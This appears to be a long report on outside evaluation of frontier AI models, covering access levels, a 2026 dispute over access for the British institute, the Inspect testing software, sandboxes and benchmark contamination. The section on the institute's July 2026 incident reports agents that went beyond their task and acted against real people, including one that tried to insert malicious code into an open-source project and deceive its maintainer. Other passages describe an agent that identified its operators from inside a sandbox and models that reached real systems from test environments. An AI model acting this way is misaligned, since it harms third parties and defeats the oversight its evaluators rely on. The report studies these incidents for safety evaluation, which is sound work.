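Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and developers have already granted parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned to prompts. But the precedents come from separate arrangements over several years, so they do not show that any evaluator has had the whole AL2 package at once.

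### Security and staffing objections

Developers worry that deeper access gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops, consulted 39 experts, and identified seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

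Some of the features most useful to evaluators can also be misused. The word probabilities that reveal rare behaviour can help a competitor work out a model's size and design. A version without refusals lets evaluators measure dangerous abilities more accurately, but a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another.

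Most proposed remedies are ordinary precautions in other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through an interface, which allows some grey-box and white-box tests without handing over the weights. It can issue accounts that expire, limit each evaluator's access to what the task requires, and log every action. It can provide a reading room on its premises for the most sensitive documents. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, but broad ones may stop evaluators from publishing findings that embarrass the company.

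Privacy-preserving access would rely less on trust. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, can run a test without exposing the model to the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model or data without revealing the underlying data. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on very large models. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

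These precautions take staff time, and a developer may have few people who know how to set them up. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person for each evaluation and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from the beginning. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside tests.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence for deeper access such as AL3, because companies have mostly volunteered for short tests with limited access, which suggests only that they find those tests worthwhile. The case for AL2 is stronger, because developers have already tried several of its parts.

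### The dispute over British access in 2026

In the first half of 2026, voluntary access looked fairly secure. Google, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements in May. The British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

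Four days before that debate, the US government had shown how quickly it could restrict access. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer because it would have been difficult to separate foreign nationals from other users.

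The institute's access problems began with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a Financial Times report that the institute had not received the model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his explanation that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

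Politico first reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models pending an American review. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* names the Office of the National Cyber Director as the source of the request and quotes an unnamed senior official who defended it as existing policy. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The evidence for the request is therefore strong, but it comes from press reports and unnamed officials rather than a published order.

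It is less clear whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint presents Anthropic as having followed the request, but the model came out more than three weeks before the request became public. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation. Anthropic may have acted on an earlier, private request or made its own decision.

Officially, the White House wanted to review models first, not to ban access to them. For a pre-release tester, the effect can be similar. If an evaluator normally gets a week with a model before launch, a week-long American review could use up all of that time.

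On 12 October Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and that Narayan did not name all the models under test. He did not mention Mythos 5.1. His statement does not prove that the institute had Argon before its launch, because 9to5Google had reported Google's announcement of the model on 30 September.

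Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption, which matches the time between Politico's report and a Telegraph story on 11 October about the reversal. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. If it began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted about six weeks.

On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that both models completed the test, GPT-6.2 Astra in just over five hours without human help. The institute ran the test without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so it had more access than ordinary customers. The newspaper does not say whether the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

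In response to the dispute, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, a critic of voluntary access, wrote that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. The Next Web countered in early September that withholding one model might be an isolated decision. The White House request made that view harder to defend, although the quick reversal showed that diplomacy could restore access. The institute wrote in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

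### Independent researchers and legal safe harbours

University researchers have no government minister to negotiate access for them, and most independent researchers use the public interface. There, a test of safeguards can look exactly like an attack. Someone who sends a model hundreds of requests for help with fraud may be measuring how often it refuses or may be planning a fraud. A company that sees only the requests may close the account in either case, leaving the researcher unable to finish or repeat the study.

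Longpre and colleagues found that companies' terms of use and their enforcement discouraged good-faith safety research. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested a model or published their findings. These fears can distort research even if no company sues, because cautious researchers may choose less risky topics and nobody will notice the studies they didn't do.

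Under a proposed safe harbour, developers would promise to protect researchers who follow agreed rules. The legal part would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a developer that promised not to sue could still cut off their access to the model.

Developers can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour could reduce this risk by requiring people to register their projects in advance, report serious weaknesses privately and avoid harming real users. But registration would bring back a form of vetting, and if developers did the vetting, they could still turn away their critics. A university or another independent body could vet projects instead.

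A safe harbour would mainly secure the access that the public already has, without giving anyone deeper access. A protected researcher with a customer account would still face the filters and see the model only after its release. That level of access is well short of AL1.

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues still described tight restrictions on independent researchers and large differences between companies, although they relied partly on studies from 2024 and early 2025. The companies' more recent promises mostly concern evaluators other than independent researchers. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would check whether systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Under the accord, which is voluntary, auditors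 may get much better access than university researchers, but this doesn't help a researcher whose account a company has closed.

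## Shared testing software and secure test environments

Researchers with working accounts also need testing software. Many use Inspect, an open-source package that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024 and that people outside the institute have contributed to since. The institute also builds simulated computer networks to test AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. These networks are much harder to share. In July 2026, agents in one of them used the internet connection the institute had given them to act against real people and organisations.

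### How Inspect handles one question

*Inspect*, AISI's online guide to the package, describes a test as a "task" with three parts. The dataset holds the questions and correct answers, the solver gets the model's answers, and the scorer marks them. Inspect saves a record of each run in a log.

The guide's example is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can tell that someone else holds a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The correct answer to where Hannah will look for it is the pantry, because she put it there. A model that has only learned to expect a mistaken character in such stories might answer "bucket", which would be right for Noah.

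The dataset stores the story and question in one column and the correct answer, "pantry", in another. The solver tells the model to reason step by step, sends the question, and then asks the model to criticise and improve its answer. The example uses a language model as the scorer because the model being tested may reply in a long sentence that mentions both places, which a program that only searched for the word "pantry" could mark wrongly.

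Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can change one without changing the others. To test a different company's model, the evaluator changes one term in the command. If two teams get different scores on the same questions, they can compare their solvers and may find that one team left out the self-criticism step.

Inspect is released under the MIT licence (AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, 2026), so companies as well as academics can use and alter it. In November 2024 AISI counted over 50 contributors to the package, including other safety institutes and AI developers. By June 2026 its count had risen to more than 240. A contributor who corrected one line counts the same as one who built a major feature, so the figure doesn't measure how much outsiders added.

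Apollo Research dropped its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its cloud evaluation platform on Inspect. AISI selected these examples to promote its software, but replacing a working in-house system takes a lot of work, so Apollo's decision is better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than a favorable quotation would be.

Other governments back testing software with somewhat different purposes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Singapore's Moonshot also comes with many public benchmarks installed. Moonshot adds tools for probing a chatbot's weaknesses by hand. NIST's Dioptra is more specialised and measures how well machine-learning models, including image classifiers, withstand attacks such as tampered inputs or training data. A company worried about sabotage of its image-recognition system might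 start with Dioptra, but it would be of little use for testing how much science a frontier model knows.

### How outsiders add tests

Inspect is software for running tests. Most of the ready-made tests are in a companion collection, Inspect Evals, which began in May 2024 as a handful of examples. It had more than 90 evaluations by September 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026, containing over 200 tasks. In its announcements, AISI sometimes gives the number of tasks as the number of evaluations.

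At first, contributors sent their code to the collection itself, and the maintainers checked it before adding it. This became unworkable as the collection grew. Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, a note to contributors, explains that tests needed different versions of the same supporting software, so adding one could break another. Thorough checking also discouraged people from submitting tests. Checking also took money. Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection in 2025, appealed for $50,000 to keep the collection going while it looked for more varied funding.

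Since 8 May 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' own online repositories. The author submits a short file that describes the test and points to one exact version of the code, and the collection lists the test in a public register. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, a program first confirms that the code is public, that the stated version exists and that no other test has the same name. Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code to check that the task works, that the description is accurate and that there are no signs of malicious behaviour, such as stealing passwords. Authors can appeal if they think Claude has blocked a test by mistake, and a human maintainer can overrule Claude's decision.

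None of these checks shows that a test measures what its author claims. The maintainers still publish guidance on validity and scoring, but authors no longer have to follow it to have a test listed. A badly designed test of medical knowledge could appear in the register as long as its code runs and its description matches. The maintainers plan to show quality ratings beside each entry and let users decide. That is probably enough for experienced evaluators, but it may not be for newcomers who take a listing as an endorsement.

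The register has made it easier to add a test, but repairing an old one has become harder. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection. According to its September release notes, *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), it accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. A graduate student who finds a wrong answer in a widely used benchmark can therefore prove the error but has to wait for someone else to correct it. If the test is in her own repository, she can correct it herself and then request that the register point to the new version.

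### The Engineering Playbook

Running a serious evaluation takes much more than Inspect. On 18 June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the other infrastructure needed, with links to any code it has released. AISI argues that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to build this infrastructure from scratch, and that the work is rarely documented.

The playbook divides a testing laboratory into five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing framework. "Isolate" keeps programs that a model writes away from other computers, with stronger barriers for riskier tests. "Connect" handles the traffic between researchers and the companies whose models they use, so the laboratory can audit requests and control its spending. "Run" covers the machines, data and computing power researchers use every day, and "Scale" is for hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

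A researcher can adopt one layer and ignore the rest. A new institute could use all five as a plan, and AISI suggests that organisations might in effect build their own version of the institute this way. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the Network's members discussed the playbook when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The playbook may be especially useful to members that have only recently begun testing, because they can see how a larger institute solved problems they have not yet faced. But the design comes from an institute with a budget of £66 million a year, and a team with much less money will have to decide what to leave out.

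### What open code does not supply

Inspect comes without a model, so users have to pay a company for access or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

A researcher's own computer is usually adequate for these tests. Generality Labs recommends about 100 GB of free disk space for its collection, and most of the tests need half a gigabyte of memory, although a few need 32 GB. The main expense is the model's computing time, especially for agents that work for hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the costs for Zero Energy, the simulated company network on which AISI published results in December. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so twenty runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $8,600. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, so the figure of just over five hours in press reports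 was probably its fastest run.

A small budget can also change the result. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing time changed how capable the agent appeared and how difficult a task it could solve. Two teams with the same code and model could therefore reach different conclusions because one ran out of money sooner. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and directs the remaining budget to where the uncertainty is greater. This reduces waste but doesn't shorten long tasks. Whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice is still an open question for the Network.

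INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with little time or money to start by asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They can then run a light test and investigate further only if it finds something. This is sensible advice for a ministry choosing a chatbot, but a light test is likely to miss rare dangers.

Skilled staff are also scarce. Software can calculate that a model scored 40%, but someone has to notice that half of the failures came from a broken tool. The maintainers of Inspect Evals have tried to train such people in five-week volunteer groups, in which one project manager supervises five to ten engineers as they turn published benchmarks into working tests.

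Testing in local languages also requires local-language data, since Inspect can run a question in Swahili only if somebody has written one. A Kenyan team that wanted to test medical advice would need fluent speakers to write realistic questions and check the marking, because a language model that scores English answers well may misjudge Swahili ones. Translating a British test would not be enough if the questions assumed British clinics and medicines. AISI's RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, covers five languages in text and speech.

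### Why test environments are harder to share

The Hannah question needs only a line of text and an answer, but an agent test needs a place for the agent to act, which may contain several computers, user accounts, files and security software. Evaluators use "sandbox" to mean the isolated part of a machine where an agent runs, and "cyber range" to mean a simulated network for practising attacks.

These environments take a long time to build and may not stay useful for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Both GPT-6 Astra models then solved it in every run they completed. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, according to The Jakarta Post. Publishing the whole environment would let others check that result, but it would also spoil the test and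 give would-be attackers a realistic place to practise.

Environments can also reveal information about the people who run them. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Before sharing its environment with outsiders, an institute would have to search it for such clues.

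A faulty barrier in a shared test environment can let an agent reach somebody else's computer, which can do more damage than a score spoiled by a wrong answer key. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents of 2026, describes how such a fault affected customers of Irregular, a company that supplies cyber tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party environments. OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same fault in one test scenario.

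The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that a supplier who discovers a fault months later can tell which customers' runs it affected. Open software already provides part of this. An entry in the Inspect Evals register identifies the exact version of a test's code, and Inspect logs the run. But neither necessarily records how the host configured the network around the test, even though the fault in these incidents was in the environment.

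### The British institute's 2026 testing incident

AISI's own incident came from an internet connection it had opened on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how the institute compared an established cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. As was common in the field, the institute gave the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

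AISI found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases this had depended on someone being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

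Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of its 35 runs (3%) and took the other two. These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, and the usual confidence intervals do not apply.

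The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour. The team found it through general monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch this evaluation as it ran.

AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The task was very hard, the instructions did not prohibit deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise.

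The incident shows the limits of published advice. AISI had already advised evaluators in its guidelines to fit the sandbox to the design of each test, and it used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. But it had accepted open internet access on its cyber ranges when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. A team that downloads the guidelines could easily make the same mistake, particularly if it has no security staff to notice unusual traffic.

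### The safeguards introduced by October 2026

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had completed a first phase of security work with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing.

The institute had made three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. The institute also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Finally, it reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable agent may try to go beyond its task. As part of that work, it had promised in the August report to add checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way.

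Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic. An agent that cannot look up a manual or download a common tool may fail at a task that a criminal's agent could complete, and the evaluator could underestimate the danger. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting approved tools and documents in the closed environment, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need. AISI aims to keep the tests realistic while limiting what agents can reach, but so far the evidence that it has succeeded comes mostly from AISI itself. In August it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the incident, which would give outsiders better evidence.

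Developers have drawn similar conclusions about their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI places sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program separate from the real one) and cuts the cluster off from the internet. It also has its strongest models try to escape. The company no longer relies on isolation alone and monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

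Few universities could afford all this, even with the playbook as a guide. An institute could instead keep a cyber range on its own machines and let vetted researchers run their agents there, much as developers let evaluators use a model without giving them the weights. The institute's security team could watch every run, but researchers would need the institute's permission for each study, and the institute would be responsible for whatever their agents did.

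## Public, partly withheld and private test questions

Written questions are much easier to share than a simulated network, but contamination can also spoil them much more easily. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check the questions' quality. Such checks matter because recent audits of well-known benchmarks found serious mistakes in a large proportion of their questions.

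### How test questions get into training data

Test questions can contaminate training data without anyone cheating. Researchers publish a benchmark with its answers, and other people copy the questions into code repositories, blog posts and forums. Developers who collect training text from the web pick up some of these copies. Training makes the model better at predicting that text, so it becomes more likely to answer the same questions correctly in an evaluation.

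Developers usually filter their training data by searching for long runs of words that match a test, often 13 in a row. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reworded question easily gets past this filter. For example, one school mathematics question asks how much Janet earns by selling her ducks' eggs. If the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" instead of laying "16 eggs per day", and the rest of the text is reworded in the same way, no long run of words matches, but the arithmetic and the answer stay the same.

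Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 2 13B, on reworded versions of whole tests. Its score on the mathematics benchmark GSM-8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and training on Chinese translations raised it nearly as much. This was a deliberate worst case, as the model trained on the rewritten MMLU questions 16 times. Accidental contamination would normally have a smaller effect.

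Public test questions can also enter training data indirectly, through synthetic data, which is text written by a language model. When a developer asks a model for thousands of practice exercises in the style of a public test, some can be the original questions with different names or numbers, either because the developer supplied the test as an example or because the model had memorized it. The developer then trains the next model on these exercises. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in a set of exercises generated by GPT-3.5.

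Recent evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that when models rewrote ordinary web pages, only 0.057% of the new documents, in the worst case, shared a run of ten words with a test question. This suggests that little was copied word for word, but a search for identical words is a weak check on text that a model has reworded. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on synthetic textbooks, acknowledges that its filter has this limitation. Such filters can also remove harmless text. According to *MiST* (2026), filtering removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples for a cybersecurity model, but some of these may have matched a test only because both named the same software vulnerability.

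*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a paper on two Nvidia models, reports a more thorough search of training data for test questions. A language model judged whether each suspicious sample was a copy, a paraphrase or a leaked answer. Nvidia removed 20,671 samples. They made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The language model caught 87.5% of one group of contaminated samples that Nvidia had planted to check it, and 79.1% of another.

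Developers have their own reason to filter test questions out of training data, because they use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to keep. If contamination inflates the scores, they may keep the wrong one.

### Remedies and their costs for outside researchers

**Canary strings** are the easiest remedy. A benchmark's creator puts the same long random code in every file, and AI developers search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it almost certainly trained on a document containing it. Outside researchers can still read, run and correct every question. But canary strings depend on developers looking for them, and they fail if somebody pastes a question into a forum without the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends protecting the files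 with a password as well, which stops automatic collection but not a person who wants to train on the test.

A **held-out set** is the part of a test that the evaluator keeps private. The evaluator publishes the other questions and compares a model's scores on the two parts. Outsiders can study the public part, but they cannot reproduce the held-out score or look for mistakes that affected it. The Government of Canada says that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. It argues that only withholding a large proportion would reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use whatever is public to generate similar training data. If an evaluator withholds 400 of 500 questions, outsiders have only 100, too few to measure small differences between models.

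The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluators can also withhold only the answers. This lets outsiders check the wording of every question, but it offers less protection because a developer can pay experts to work out the answers.

**Private sets** stay with a trusted host, which runs the test and publishes the scores. Evaluators often have to keep questions private when they could help an attacker. Researchers have to persuade the host to test their model, and they may not be able to see which questions the model got wrong. The host has limited time and money, so it has to turn some researchers away.

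**Regular replacement** works because a developer cannot train on a question that nobody has written yet. Yang and colleagues recommended fresh, one-time exams similar to programming contests. Somebody has to keep paying for new questions. Researchers comparing an old model with a new one must also run both on the same version, which is impossible if the company has withdrawn the old model. But the host can publish each retired set, so outsiders can eventually check it.

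### What a gap between two scores means

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 science questions, divides them randomly into two sets of 100, and publishes one set. A year later, a new model answers 83 of the public questions and 70 of the held-out questions correctly. The Wilson 95% interval is again about 74% to 89% for the public score, and about 60% to 78% for the held-out score. These intervals overlap slightly, but that does not settle whether the scores really differ. For that, the evaluator needs an interval for the gap itself:

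(p₁ − p₂) ± z√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and z is 1.96. The gap is 13 points and the margin is about 11.6 points, so the interval runs from roughly 1 to 25 points.

The interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in how the questions were split between the sets. Chance is still possible, since an evaluator who tested 20 uncontaminated models this way should expect about one to show a gap this convincing. The size of the gap is also very uncertain. A true gap of 1 point would hardly matter, while one of 25 points would make the public score almost useless as a measure of ability.

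The gap also does not prove that contamination caused it. If the evaluator wrote the held-out questions later instead of dividing one set at random, they might be harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If that model also does about 13 points worse on the held-out set, the difference in difficulty probably explains the gap. Even with clear evidence of contamination, the evaluator would not know how the questions got into the training data or whether anyone put them there on purpose.

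More held-out questions would narrow the interval, as long as both scores stayed the same:

| Public questions | Held-out questions | Approximate 95% interval for the 13-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 to 25 |
| 100 | 400 | 4 to 22 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 to 21 |
| 400 | 400 | 7 to 19 |

The first 300 extra held-out questions narrow the interval more than the next 600, because held-out questions don't reduce the uncertainty in the public score. Even an unlimited number of them would only narrow the interval to about 6 to 20. An evaluator with 800 questions would get a narrower interval by publishing half of them than by publishing 100 and withholding 700.

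### Private tests that pass through developers' hands

Any host that tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to the company that runs the model. The non-profit ARC Prize has organised its benchmarks around this problem. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

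Anyone can download the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two further sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and accepts some risk of a leak. It reserves the fully private set for programs that run without outside help in its competition. In the 2025 contest, entrants saw their progress on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize (2025) planned to score entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed.

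ARC Prize forbids companies from keeping copies of the semi-private tasks, but it has to trust them to comply. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and compares public with semi-private scores. A large gap between the scores can be suspicious, but ARC Prize also treats a gap that shrinks over time as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

Gaps between public and semi-private scores can be hard to interpret. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public tasks and 14% on the semi-private ones. Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, fell from 39% to 17%, although it could not have learned the puzzles from web text as modern chatbots do. Its developer may have tuned it to the public tasks, but those tasks were also easier. When ARC Prize verifies an outside entry on ARC-AGI-1,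 it now accepts a difference of up to 10 points as normal.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the sets more closely and accepts a difference of only 3 percentage points between a system's scores on them. This limit seems strict. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, its scores on two sets of 120 would often differ by more than 3 points by chance, unless the matching removes most of the random variation.

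Secrecy also protects a test less if the hidden questions closely resemble the public ones. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although its prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. They concluded that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material and that this was helping it with the hidden tasks too, but they could not say by how much. In the science example, dividing the questions at random makes the comparison fair, but the two sets are then so alike that training on the public questions may raise both scores. The 13-point gap would then understate the effect of that training. ARC Prize responded by changing the format to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

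ARC Prize's rules leave many researchers with only the public tasks. It verifies commercial models only from companies with revenue of more than $10 million a month, and it spends at most $10,000 on a run. A university team can ask for verification if it publishes its whole system as open source and packages it to run in under 12 hours. ARC Prize selects a small number of these entries and may reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost. Everyone else can post an unverified score on a community leaderboard. ARC Prize sets these limits partly to save money and partly because each test exposes the hidden tasks again.

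### When one developer has more access than others

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives them no access to its hidden tasks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, under a different arrangement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired mathematicians to write original problems and kept almost all of them unpublished.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has all the questions and solutions except 50 solutions that Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The test was therefore largely open to OpenAI but private for its competitors and independent researchers.

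Many of the mathematicians did not know this. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that it should have told them more.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained a model on the problems. But a company can benefit from seeing the problems without training on them, for example by finding out which kinds its models fail and working on those. Unequal access also makes disagreements harder to settle. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 32% for a model that scored 11% in Epoch AI's test. Different tools or settings could explain the gap, but independent researchers could not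 rerun the test to find out.

Continually changing the questions does not remove the problem either. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

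This practice inflates ratings even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating includes some luck:

E[max(β̂₁, β̂₂, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

The left side is the average rating of the best of n versions, and the right side is the average rating of any one version. To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy received 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Singh and colleagues' simulation used versions of differing quality and produced larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for them, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

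The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with published weights together received less than a third. When the researchers increased the Arena's share of a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This shows how useful the data could be, but not that Google or OpenAI used it this way.

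Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they had started the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely on the site. The duplicate-model experiment does not depend on their motives, and the organisers of any leaderboard could repeat it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses the findings to support a broader claim, that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. It offers no new test of this claim, and Singh and colleagues' data do not establish it.

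Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, limit each company to perhaps three private model versions at a time, and apply the same rules to everyone when removing models. A host with a secret test could adopt similar rules without revealing its questions. ARC Prize already tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool.

### Who finds the mistakes

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to repair the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults.

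This figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty. Still, at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. One faulty problem was to add a feature to a programming tool. The automatic test rejected every solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", although that name was not in the instructions.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some of the original repairs. Gemini could give details of a problem and its solution from the task's identification number alone.

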